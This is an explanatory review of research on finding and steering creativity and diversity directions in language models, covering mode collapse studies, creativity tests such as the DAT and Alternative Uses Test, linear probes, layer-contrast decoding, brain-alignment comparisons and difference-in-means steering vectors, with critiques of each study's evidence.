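# How directions for creativity and diversity are found in language models, and what steering them does

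## What a creativity direction is and how creativity is measured

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes long lists of numbers that determine which tokens are likely to come next. A creativity direction is a pattern in those numbers that researchers interpret as representing creative or varied writing. They usually find one by comparing the model's internal numbers on different kinds of text. They test it by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the pattern while the model writes, and looking at how the text changes. Their tools come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and many of their tests come from the psychology of creativity.

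### Repetition in open-ended answers

Much of the interest in such directions comes from a defect of current models, which tend to give much the same answer when asked the same open question many times. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) documented this on a large scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that users had typed into a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They passed every answer through an embedding model, a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common.

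In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, wrote overlapping phrases for the same iPhone case advertisement. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, "time is a river" dominated. Mode collapse is the usual name for this concentration of a model's answers on a few favourites.

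The size of the effect is disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline, since any two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. They took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Depending on how they identified different ideas, 20% or 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Among Jiang and colleagues' ordinary same-request pairs, 61.2% did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That rate is two to three times the stricter baseline, so the effect is real, but a good deal smaller than the original comparison suggests. The river metaphor also remains common in newer models, appearing in 80.5% of the 750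 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 of them.

Neither paper has a human baseline, and without one it is hard to call any level of similarity excessive. "Time is a river," for example, is an old human metaphor. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) supplies a human baseline for short fiction. Thennal D K and Hatzel took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with two human stories for each, and had ten models each write two stories per prompt. They compared the stories in triplets, in which a judge picks which of two candidate stories has a narrative closer to that of a reference story. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 86% of 100 triplets. The full comparison used an automatic method, which agreed with the annotators 82% of the time.

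When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, that candidate was closer to the reference 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. When the reference and one candidate were both written by humans, the human candidate was closer only 30.8% of the time. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another human's. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret this as models converging on an average narrative that is fairly close to many human stories but lacks their variety. They kept only human stories with at least 100 upvotes, so the comparison is with well-liked amateur fiction and may not hold for human writing in general.

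The obvious remedies did little in this study. Models that were shown all the earlier stories and told to write something as different as possible still produced similar stories. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, helped only one of the three versions of a small model tested, the one not yet trained on human preferences. Prompting helped more in Schaeffer and colleagues' study, but on a different measure. Rewording the request spread the metaphors over a wider region of embedding space without significantly increasing the number of distinct ideas.

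This question matters for steering, because steering changes a trained model's behavior while it is in use. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a version of *Artificial Hivemind* that says the remedy has to come from training. Another version treats interventions during use as an important part of the remedy and training as a second part. The evidence so far shows only that one sampling method and some prompts fall short, and none of it concerns interventions on the model's internal state, such as steering.

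### Activations, layers and directions

Inside a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token of the text has its own running list of numbers, often several thousand long. The model passes this list through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer reads the list, together with information from earlier tokens, computes an update and adds it. If *h* is the list at one layer, the next layer receives

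*h*(next) = *h* + update(*h*, earlier tokens).

After the last layer, the model converts the list for the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. The running list is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation. Because layers only add to the stream, anything an early layer or a researcher adds can stay available to all later layers.

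An activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A direction in that space is another list of the same length, *v*. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store many concepts as directions: the further an activation lies along *v*, the more strongly the concept is present. If that is right, two operations become simple. To read the concept, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. To steer, add the direction to the activation with some strength α:

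*h*(steered) = *h* + α*v*.

For example, if an activation has only two entries, (2, 1), and the direction *v* is (0, 1), the reading is 2×0 + 1×1 = 1. Steering with strength 3 adds 3*v* to the activation, giving (2, 4). The reading rises to 4, and the first entry doesn't change. When *v* is used for steering, it is called a steering vector, and researchers commonly obtain it by contrasting activations on two sets of texts.

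The hypothesis is a working assumption, and there are two reasons to be careful with it here. First, models seem to represent more features than they have neurons (superposition), so the directions for different concepts cannot all be at right angles, and pushing a model along one will also move it along others. Second, and specific to creativity, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *CreativityNeuro*, a study of steering for divergent thinking, that creativity is a property of the response, not of the prompt that asks for it. A direction that separates "surprise me" from "be precise" may therefore represent only the instruction, and not what makes an answer good.

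### Three tests of a functional concept

The claim that a model has a creativity direction can mean several things, which can be stated as increasingly strict tests.

The reading test checks whether the concept can be read from activations. Researchers usually run it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the text from activations. If the probe can tell creative from uncreative passages that it has not seen before, the activations contain information that correlates with creativity. This is weak evidence because the probe may be detecting length, genre or unusual vocabulary instead, and even if it does detect creativity, the model may not use that information when it writes.

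The intervention test checks whether changing the direction changes the output in the expected way. A direction that passes is a functional concept in the minimal sense, because it causally affects the output. But almost any large push on the residual stream will change the text, and random changes can make a set of answers more varied just by making some of them worse. A fair test therefore needs a comparison, such as a push of the same size in a random direction.

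A direction deserves to be called a creativity direction only if it passes the specificity test, which means that steering it changes only creativity and does so even on tasks that weren't used to find it. If a direction raises scores on a word-listing test but leaves stories unchanged, it has probably captured something about listing words. If it makes stories more original but also makes factual answers wrong, it is a creativity direction only in a loose sense, since it is equally an inaccuracy direction.

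An August 2026 paper on language-model training shows how one part of this can be made exact. It does not study creativity, but it separates information that is present in activations from information that the model needs for its predictions. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, break the activations at one layer into component directions and then try to keep as few of them as possible. The reduced activation is

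*â* = *b* + Σ *z*ᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is a component direction, *u*ᵢ is the amount of it in the original activation, and *b* is a fixed offset. The number *z*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the component to keep. An optimiser chooses the *z*ᵢ to preserve some target while paying a penalty for everything it keeps. Bernas and colleagues then put *â* into the model in place of the original activation and measure the damage on texts that they had held back. A set of components is functionally sufficient, for a given target, if the target survives.

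They tried four targets on seven models, each at several layers and stages of training:

| What the selection had to preserve | Share of components kept | Shift in predictions (relative) | Accuracy lost (points) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| What a simple readout can decode from it | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.959 |
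| The activation at the end of training, rebuilt from an earlier stage | 28.6% | 0.093 | 2.68 | 1.006 |

The row for the model's own predictions shows an error of 0.959. Replacing every activation with the average would give an error of 1, so almost all the variation in the activations is gone, yet the predictions barely change. Bernas and colleagues explain this with an approximation that holds for small changes: the effect on the predictions is half the squared size of the error multiplied by the network's average sensitivity in the direction of that error. A large error therefore has no effect on the predictions if it lies in a direction that later layers don't use. By the same reasoning, steering along a direction may have very little effect even if a probe can easily read it.

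The gap between 83.4% and 6.6% is not a reliable measure of how much information goes unused. Bernas and colleagues note that it may arise partly because they used one penalty setting for all the targets, whose losses are on different scales. Their experiments test sufficiency by removing components and checking that behaviour stays the same, but steering needs a component that changes behaviour when added. The models have about a billion parameters or fewer, and the measurements cover a single predicted token per text. Applying the method to creativity would require a target such as the originality of a finished story, which is much harder to compute than the probability of the next token.

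### Creativity and diversity

Researchers often call an answer creative if it is both novel and useful. Creativity in this sense is a property of a single answer, judged against what people would ordinarily say. Diversity is a property of a set of answers to the same prompt, and it means how much they differ from one another. A model can have one without the other, since it could repeat one brilliant answer fifty times or give fifty different dull ones.

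A model can score higher than the average person on a creativity test and still give far less varied answers than people do as a group. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) asked several models and 100,000 people to list ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. GPT-4's lists scored above the human average, though the most creative tenth of the participants beat every model. But "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "elephant" in 60%, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4% of people's lists.

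Thennal D K and Hatzel describe narrative diversity as related to creativity but distinct from it, and then conclude that, within their conception of creativity, today's models are not creative storytellers. Their triplets measure how alike the stories are, but not whether any one story is good or original, so the conclusion follows only if we also assume that a creative writer would not repeat himself.

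Psychologists also distinguish divergent thinking, which produces many different ideas, from convergent thinking, which finds a correct answer that meets the constraints. In a typical test question for convergent thinking, from *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials*, people must find one word that goes with "widow", "bite" and "monkey" (the answer is "spider"). Creative work presumably needs both kinds of thinking. Steering studies have mostly aimed at divergent thinking, which Schapiro and colleagues, following the psychologist Mark Runco, treat as a sign of creative potential and not as creativity itself.

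### The measures

The word-listing test is the Divergent Association Task, or DAT. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, introduced it with 8,914 participants. Each person names ten words that are as different from each other as possible, and a program scores the list by the average distance in meaning between the words. "Cat" and "dog" are close together, "cat" and "thimble" far apart. The usual scoring keeps the first seven valid words and looks up a fixed embedding for each. For *N* words with embeddings **v**₁ to **v**_N,

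DAT = 100 / (*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(**v**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ)), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*.

The sum counts every pair twice, once in each order, so the divisor is *N*(*N* − 1). For example, if three words have pairwise cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. These add up to 2.4, or 4.8 when each pair counts twice. The divisor is 6, so the score is 100/6 × 4.8 = 80. This is slightly above the average of 78.26 in the human sample that Schapiro and colleagues use for reference, which has 9,297 people and a standard deviation of 6.73.

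The DAT averages the distances between pairs of words within one answer, so it doesn't measure variety across answers. A model that returned those same three words every time would score 80 every time. The score doesn't measure usefulness either, because a list of words has no purpose to serve. The test is popular with people who study models largely because it is fast and needs no human judges, but researchers disagree about whether it measures the same ability in a model as in a person.

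The Alternative Uses Test, or AUT, is older and closer to the ordinary idea of creativity. Test-takers list unusual uses for a common object. For a brick, using it as a paperweight is a more creative answer than building a house with it. Scoring schemes for people often include fluency (the number of uses), flexibility (the number of different categories they fall into) and originality (as judged by human raters). Fluency means little for a model, because it will keep listing uses for as long as the prompt requires. Schapiro and colleagues have raters score originality, surprise and utility, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The utility score helps identify answers that are strange but worthless. However, the ratings are slow to collect and depend on who gives them.

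The standard measure of diversity across answers is embedding homogeneity, which *Artificial Hivemind* uses. It is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of *n* answers to a prompt, so lower values mean more variety. It measures repetition when the answers come from one model and convergence when they come from different models. The measure has a high floor of about 0.7, and an average hides how the answers are distributed. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a mean of 0.8 could equally come from mild rewordings of a single idea or from one dominant idea and a minority of quite different ones. Embeddings also respond to style. In their prompting experiment, an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised one measure of how many dimensions the pooled answers spread over from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99,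 a change they could not distinguish from chance.

Vocabulary entropy works on words directly. Pool all the words a model gives over many DAT lists, let *p*(*w*) be the share of the pool that word *w* takes up, and compute

*H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) ln *p*(*w*).

A model that always listed the same ten words equally often would have *H* = ln 10, about 2.3, and one that used a thousand words equally often would have about 6.9. The exponential of *H* gives the effective number of equally common words, here 10 and 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate their effective number of ideas in the same way. Researchers often report entropy beside a cruder measure, the ten most frequent words' share of all the words listed. In the six unsteered models that Schapiro and colleagues tested, that share averaged 25.5%, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the top thirty words in all three model families.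 Entropy ignores meaning, so a model that started to alternate between "ocean" and "sea" would raise its entropy without adding a new idea.

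## Reading creativity from a model's activations

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation *h* into a prediction *ŷ* about the text:

*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*).

Researchers train only the weights *W* and the offset *b*, and leave the language model unchanged. For a yes-or-no property such as "creative", *W* has one number for each entry of *h*. *Wh* then measures *h* along a single direction, and *g* converts that measurement into a probability. Training the probe means searching for the direction that best separates creative examples from uncreative ones.

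In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for truthfulness that researchers studying creativity later borrowed. They took 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, paired each with true and false answers, and ran the 5,918 question-answer pairs through LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. At the last token of each pair, they recorded the output of every attention head. Each layer has many of these heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes were no more accurate than guessing (50%), while the best reached 83.3%.

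A good probe score shows only that a direction in the activations correlates with the labels, because training rewards any direction that separates them, whatever it represents. Li and colleagues found a 40% gap between the accuracy of their probes and the accuracy of the model's answers, so much of what the probes could read never reached the output.

Researchers keep probes simple because a larger classifier may learn the task by itself, according to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022). Its success would then be weak evidence about the language model. But a low score from a linear probe isn't conclusive, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't pick up.

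### Measuring creativity in code

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) studied whether methods that reduce hallucination (producing false statements) also make a model less creative, and they used probes to explain one of their results.

Their main test was NeoCoder, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* from 199 problems on Codeforces, a programming contest website. The problems are of the easiest grade, and each comes with 30 correct human solutions. To force unusual answers, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 solve a problem and list the techniques in its solution, such as a for loop or recursion. They then banned one of those techniques and posed the problem again. They repeated this to add up to five constraints per problem, though only 97 problems reached five.

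NeoCoder gives two scores. The convergent score is the share of solutions that pass every test and avoid every forbidden technique. The divergent score compares the set *T* of techniques in a solution with the set *H* of techniques in the human solutions to the same problem. It is the average over all solutions of

(number of techniques in *T* but not in *H*) / (number of techniques in *T*).

A program that uses four techniques, one of which no human solution uses, has a divergent score of 0.25. Despite its name, the score measures how novel each answer is, not how much a set of answers differ from one another. It also doesn't depend on whether the program works, and Lu and colleagues warn that wrong answers often score high.

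Banerjee and colleagues also used CS4, a benchmark in which a model revises a story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. Its divergent score multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences. A story that repeats fewer phrases can score higher even if it contains no new ideas.

They tested three ways of reducing hallucination on Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B, but used fewer of these models for the stories. In Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, generates questions to check it, and revises. This raised divergent scores for most models. The largest increase was about 12.5% of the original score, for the smallest Llama on NeoCoder. Retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt, had little effect on NeoCoder, the only benchmark where they tried it. The third method, DoLa, lowered divergent scores.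 None of the three changed convergent scores much.

The losses from DoLa were mostly small. On NeoCoder they were 0.5% to 1% for Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen-Coder, and 1% to 2.5% for Llama 1B. Mistral lost up to about 2.5% but gained about 3% at one constraint level. On stories, Llama 1B lost up to 8% and the other two models lost 2% to 3%. Each figure is the mean of three runs, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. But DoLa lowered scores fairly consistently, and Banerjee and colleagues set out to explain why.

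### Which layers predict novel code

DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, depends on a technique known as early exit. Early exit takes the conversion into token probabilities that normally follows the last layer and applies it to an intermediate layer, which gives that layer's provisional prediction. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, use the example of the capital of Washington state. The wrong answer, "Seattle", has a similar probability at every depth, while the probability of "Olympia" rises in the higher layers. DoLa therefore scores each candidate token *x* by

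log *q*_N(*x*) − log *q*_M(*x*),

where *q*_N is the final layer's probability and *q*_M is the probability from an earlier layer, chosen afresh for each token as the one whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. Tokens whose probability rises through the layers gain. The method considers only tokens that have at least a tenth of the top token's final probability. On a test of truthful and informative answers, it improved four Llama models by 12 to 17 percentage points.

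Banerjee and colleagues suspected that early layers hold the more exploratory predictions and that DoLa subtracts them out. Using the procedure from *Inference-Time Intervention*, they trained a probe on each attention head to predict whether the model was about to write a divergently creative program. They kept only solutions that were correct and met the constraints, so that the probe could not succeed just by distinguishing working code from nonsense. Because few solutions qualified, they added programs written under the three hallucination-reduction methods. Before reading the model's activations, they also gave it part of each program as input, and about 40% of the program worked best on a small validation set.

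They then combined the heads' results into one score per layer. Early layers correlated more strongly with creative output than late ones.

This fits the suspicion only loosely. The layer scores are relative to the best layer, so they compare the layers but don't measure how well any of them predicts. A bigger problem is that the model has already received 40% of the program. If a novel technique appears in that part, the probe can succeed by recognising it rather than anticipating it. We would also expect early layers to support recognising a particular piece of syntax, since they tend to represent words and grammar, while later layers represent more abstract properties. The result is therefore compatible both with early layers driving creative choices and with early layers merely registering unusual code.

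Chuang and colleagues found that contrasting with lower layers in DoLa worked best for long texts and reasoning, while contrasting with upper layers worked best for short factual answers. DoLa therefore subtracts early layers only in some settings. They also mention a related method, autocontrastive decoding, which contrasts layers in small models to *increase* diversity, so subtracting one layer's predictions from another's can't be enough by itself to make a model less creative.

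A method that doesn't use probes gives similarly mixed results. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) let four Llama models exit at each layer in turn and answer the same trivia question 50 times, using only questions with at least three acceptable answers. Their creativity score measured diversity among correct answers by counting the distinct groups. They combined it with the error rate to find the layer that best balanced creativity and accuracy. In the 1-billion-parameter model this was layer 4. In LLaMA 3-8B the highest score came from layer 30, near the end, but they chose layer 8 because exiting earlier saves computation. Their conclusion that the best layer tends to come early in larger models therefore partly reflects a preference for saving computation.

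The probes' performance also depended on which model wrote the programs they were trained on. Banerjee and colleagues first trained them on programs by Llama 8B and got poor results on Qwen-Coder and Mistral. The results improved substantially when they trained the probes on each model's own programs instead. They attribute this to differences between the models' internal representations, which is plausible. But a probe that detected novelty in the code itself should work reasonably well on novel code from another source. The poor results suggest that the probes detected something narrower, such as how one model's unusual programs differ from its usual ones.

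### Changing the layers' weight in the output

To test whether early layers matter for creativity and don't just predict it, Banerjee and colleagues changed how much each layer counts when the model chooses a token. They took the five layers with the highest probe scores, call them *A*, and the five with the lowest, *B*. In words, a token's new score is its DoLa score, plus a bonus if the *A* layers give it a high probability, minus a penalty if the *B* layers do. In symbols,

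score(*x*) = log *q*_N(*x*) − log *q*_M(*x*) + α [ Σ γ log *q*ₐ(*x*) − Σ γ log *q*_b(*x*) ],

where *a* runs over the layers in *A* and *b* over those in *B*. They set α to 1 and γ to 0.5, and kept DoLa's rule that excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability. The model then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token.

If each of the five *A* layers gives a token a probability of 0.02 and each of the five *B* layers gives it 0.01, the bracket is 5 × 0.5 × ln 2, or about 1.73. This multiplies the token's weight by about 5.7 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A twofold difference between the layers' probabilities can therefore have a considerable effect on which token is chosen.

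With this rule, divergent scores rose on NeoCoder for Llama and Qwen-Coder and on CS4 for Llama 8B, the only model tested there, while convergent scores held up. This shows more than a probe alone could, because the intervention changed the output in the predicted direction. However, the NeoCoder comparison is with DoLa, not the unmodified model, so part of the gain may only reverse a drop caused by DoLa. For Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder, that drop was at most about 1%.

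The intervention also differs from steering in the usual sense because it changes output probabilities and adds nothing to the residual stream. It uses the probes only to rank the layers and does not use the directions they found. A success is therefore evidence that predictions from these layers favour novel code, but not that a particular direction is a functional concept.

Even the claim about layers needs a control, such as the same procedure with ten randomly chosen layers. Banerjee and colleagues call the *B* layers "anti-correlated", but they are the five with the lowest probe scores, and a layer from which creativity is hard to read does not necessarily work against it. The formula itself might also explain the result. If the *B* layers are late in the model, as the pattern of correlations suggests, their predictions may closely resemble the final layer's. If they were identical,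 the formula would add log *q*_N once and subtract it two and a half times. It would then favour the less likely of the plausible tokens, which alone could make unusual techniques more common.

### Comparing activations with brain scans

Another method doesn't require labeling the activations for creativity. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) compared models with people doing the Alternative Uses Test in a brain scanner. The scans came from an earlier study of 170 people, eight of whom they excluded. The participants thought of creative uses for everyday objects and, in a control task, named physical properties of the objects. For a kite, one person answered "a paper to write on" in the first task and "rectangular" in the second. There were 46 objects, and each person saw about half of them in each task.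 Ismayilzada and colleagues gave the same instructions and objects to 24 models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and recorded the activations at every layer.

Brain scans and activations have no common units, so Ismayilzada and colleagues compared patterns of similarity. For every pair of objects, they measured how much the brain's responses differ and how much the model's activations differ. Alignment is the rank correlation between these two sets of differences. It is high when objects that produce similar brain responses also produce similar activations. They divided each score by the maximum that the noise in the scans allows, and used each model's best layer. They focused on the default mode network, a group of brain regions that neuroscientists associate with creative thought.

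After reading the prompt but before writing anything, larger models aligned better with this network (*r* = 0.55), as did models whose answers another language model scored as more creative (*r* = 0.52). Neither correlation was significant when the participants and models listed physical properties, or in the brain network for movement. Replacing the instructions with an empty prompt or a row of meaningless symbols also removed both correlations.

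The evidence for the correlation with model size is much stronger than the evidence for the correlation with creative performance. The size correlation is higher when calculated from ranks (0.65), and it holds when different participants are used to choose the best layer and to measure alignment. The correlation with creative performance falls to 0.26 on ranks, which is not significant, and removing the smallest model lowers the ordinary correlation from 0.52 to 0.40. The size result uses the activation at the prompt's last token, while the performance result uses an average over all tokens, and each correlation is weaker with the other method. Larger models are usually better at many things, so the size result alone does not show a link to creativity.

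Both correlations weakened once the models had written their answers. This may be because models of all sizes converge on similar answers, or because their answers differ from human ones in length and structure. Differences between model families may also contribute, since both correlations stayed high among the five Gemma 3 models (0.95 for size and 0.97 for performance), though five models is a very small sample.

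Ismayilzada and colleagues also split the human answers by how creative raters judged them to be. After generation, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for creativity aligned with brain responses associated with the more creative answers, but showed no reliable positive alignment with those for the rest. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning aligned negatively with the more creative group. Neither result is robust. At the study's main cutoff between the groups, the creativity-trained model's alignment with the more creative group has a median of 0.28 and a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.50, which includes zero. The reasoning model's negative alignment did not appear in a comparable Qwen model.

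Ismayilzada and colleagues found that the best-aligned layer was most often about a fifth of the way through the model when they used the last token, but the main peak moved to the final layers when they averaged over all tokens. Whether "creative" activations appear in early or late layers may therefore depend on how researchers extract them. The study doesn't provide a direction that can be added to a model, and the researchers describe their evidence as correlational. They name probes for creativity-relevant features as a natural next step.

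### What a creativity probe may have learned

A probe can seem to detect a concept when it is mostly detecting things that tend to accompany it. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), which covered 148 concepts simpler than creativity, probes trained without any examples of the target concept reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

A probe can detect topic instead of the quality it was trained to find. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal features contribute to a probe for positive and negative sentiment. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative texts, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than its sentiment. A creativity probe trained on poems and manuals could likewise learn only to tell poems from manuals, and it would appear accurate until it was tested on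 a dull poem.

In NeoCoder, length and difficulty are the more obvious risks. Forty percent of a long program is longer than forty percent of a short one, so the probe has access to length. Each added constraint makes a problem harder and pushes solutions towards less common techniques, so a probe could predict novelty from the number of constraints rather than from how the model solves the problem. The programs that Banerjee and colleagues took from the hallucination-reduction methods add another risk, because Chain of Verification raised divergent scores and DoLa lowered them. If the methods contributed unequally to the creative and uncreative examples, a probe could succeed by recognising the method. Restricting the data to correct solutions prevents the probe from relying on correctness, but it could still rely on length, difficulty or method.

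Better controls are available. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, describes a measure called selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on a control task. Measuring it guards against probes that can learn almost any labels. For creativity, it would also help to compare novel and ordinary solutions to the same problem, under the same constraints and of similar length. If a probe still separated them, that would be decent evidence that the activations contain information about novelty. If it did so before the novel technique appeared in the code, that would be evidence that the information precedes the choice.

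Only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information. The same review describes experiments that removed grammatical information from a model's activations and then measured its performance. Removing some of the information that probes could read accurately had no major effect. The equivalent test for creativity would be to remove the probe's direction and see whether novel techniques become rarer while correctness stays the same. Some researchers skip this step and use an activation's similarity to a direction as a creativity score, so any confounds in the direction also affect the score. A direction that detects creativity well can still work poorly for producing it, because the differences that best separate finished examples may not be the ones that later layers respond to.

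## Adding a direction built from contrasting texts

Many researchers steer a model without training a classifier. They collect creative and uncreative texts, average the model's activations on each set, and subtract one average from the other. This method, called difference in means, is the simplest way to obtain a steering vector, and the first direct attempts to steer for creativity used it.

### From paired texts to a steering vector

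The two sets of texts should differ, as nearly as possible, only in the concept. Researchers often write them in pairs, such as an imaginative and a dull answer to the same question, but they can also take answers that the model itself wrote and sort them by their score on a test such as the DAT. They run every text through the model and record the activation at one layer, often at the last token. The direction is

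*v* = (mean of creative − mean of uncreative) / ‖mean of creative − mean of uncreative‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the length gives *v* a length of 1, so that the steering strength alone sets the size of the push.

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as English grammar, contributes equally to both averages and disappears in the subtraction. Quirks of individual texts mostly average out. But every average difference between the sets remains, including any that the researchers overlooked. For example, if the creative texts are longer, *v* will partly represent length.

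For example, suppose activations have two entries and average (3, 5) on the creative texts and (0, 1) on the uncreative ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the model produces an activation of (1, 0) while writing. Its reading along *v* is 0.6, and because it has length 1, its cosine similarity with *v* is also 0.6. Steering with strength 3 adds (1.8, 2.4), which gives (2.8, 2.4). The reading is now 3.6 and the length about 3.69, so the cosine similarity is about 0.98, and the activation points nearly along *v*.

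The same push has much less effect on a larger activation. Starting from (100, 0), it gives (101.8, 2.4), and the cosine rises only from 0.60 to 0.62. Activation sizes differ between models, so strengths can't be compared across them. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, needed strengths between 0.55 and 1 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and between 15 and 21 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, although all their directions had length 1. No formula gives the right layer or strength, so researchers try several and read the results. A push that is too weak does nothing, and one that is too strong makes the text incoherent.

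Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the difference between a model's activations on contrasting texts to the residual stream while the model writes. The texts usually come in pairs that share a prompt, one with a desired answer and the other with an undesired one.

### An early test with story prompts

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues applied difference in means directly to creativity in *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity* (December 2024). (A different Olson introduced the DAT.) The paper is short and covers only one small model, Llama-3-8B, so it is best read as early work.

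They drew 500 prompts at random from a creative-writing collection and had GPT-4o write an uncreative version of each. They calculated the difference in means at layer 8 of 32, a layer they chose by steering at different depths and reading the output. Steering in the earliest layers sometimes produced meaningless text, and steering near the last layers changed little. They set the steering strength to 3 by hand after early tests.

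The same direction also served as a creativity score. If *h*₀ is the activation on the prompt and *h*₁ to *h*_T are the activations on the *T* tokens that the model writes, the score is the average cosine similarity with the direction:

score = 1/(*T* + 1) × Σ cos(*h*ₜ, *v*), summed over *t* = 0 to *T*.

Olson and colleagues generated stories from prompts they had not used to find the direction. They used the original prompts, uncreative versions of them, and the uncreative versions with steering. The model's activations were much more similar to the direction when it wrote from the original prompts or with steering than when it wrote from the uncreative prompts without steering. The researchers conclude that the model represents creativity internally and can accurately track how creative a story is.

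This conclusion is too strong. For the steered stories, the higher score may simply result from adding the vector, which makes an activation more similar to that vector, as the rise from 0.60 to 0.98 in the example shows. Olson and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated the cosine before or after the addition. If they calculated it before, the higher score would reflect the text the model had written so far, which would be real evidence. For the unsteered stories, the score distinguishes original prompts from GPT-4o's rewritten ones, and the average includes the prompt's own activation. The score therefore passes the reading test for this pair of categories, but this doesn't show that it could rank two stories written from the same prompt.

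Judges' opinions of the text are therefore the more important evidence. Ratings from 0 to 9 were uninformative, because Llama-3-8B and the larger Llama-3-70B often gave about 7 to every kind of story. Olson and colleagues then showed judges two answers to the same uncreative prompt, one steered and one not, and asked which was more creative. Llama-3-8B judged its own answers poorly, but Llama-3-70B did about as well as a human annotator, with agreement above 70%. This figure appears to be the share of pairs in which the judge picked the steered answer. If so, guessing would give 50%.

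The 70% figure is hard to weigh because the paper doesn't give the number of pairs or annotators. A judge who guessed would reach at least 70% about 6% of the time with 20 pairs, but almost never with 100. The agreement of Llama-3-70B adds some support, though its judgments are hardly independent because it is a larger model from the same family.

### Creativity or eventfulness

The greater problem with this study is how GPT-4o made the prompts uncreative. Olson and colleagues print five of the pairs. In one, the original prompt asks for a news story about a space tanker that crashes and spills its cargo, and in the uncreative version the tanker delivers its cargo without incident. In another, angry beach-dwellers become indifferent. In a third, a narrator who thinks he is dying instead thinks he is tired. Of the remaining two uncreative prompts, one adds an instruction that everything should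 go as planned, and the other adds that an interrogation should end quickly and without surprises.

In each pair, GPT-4o mostly removed danger, conflict or surprise, so the difference in means would represent eventfulness at least as much as creativity. A good writer can be original about an uneventful delivery, and a story about a crash can consist entirely of clichés. The texts in each pair also have different authors, and several of the rewritten prompts are longer and contain explicit negations. The subtraction would keep all of these differences. Olson and colleagues acknowledge part of this, saying that their notion of creativity is closely tied to creative writing and its common subject matter.

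Their one printed comparison of steered and unsteered text fits this interpretation. The prompt describes survivors of an apocalypse who follow the advice of a Magic Eight Ball, a fortune-telling toy, "but nothing particularly significant happens". In the printed excerpt, the unsteered model comments on the toy's role and asks the user what its significance might be, instead of writing a story. The steered model begins a scene in which a survivor asks whether the group will find salvation or succumb to the ruins of civilisation. Most readers would call the steered answer more creative, but largely because it is a story. It also introduces the kind of high stakes that the prompt ruled out, so it is arguably a less useful answer.

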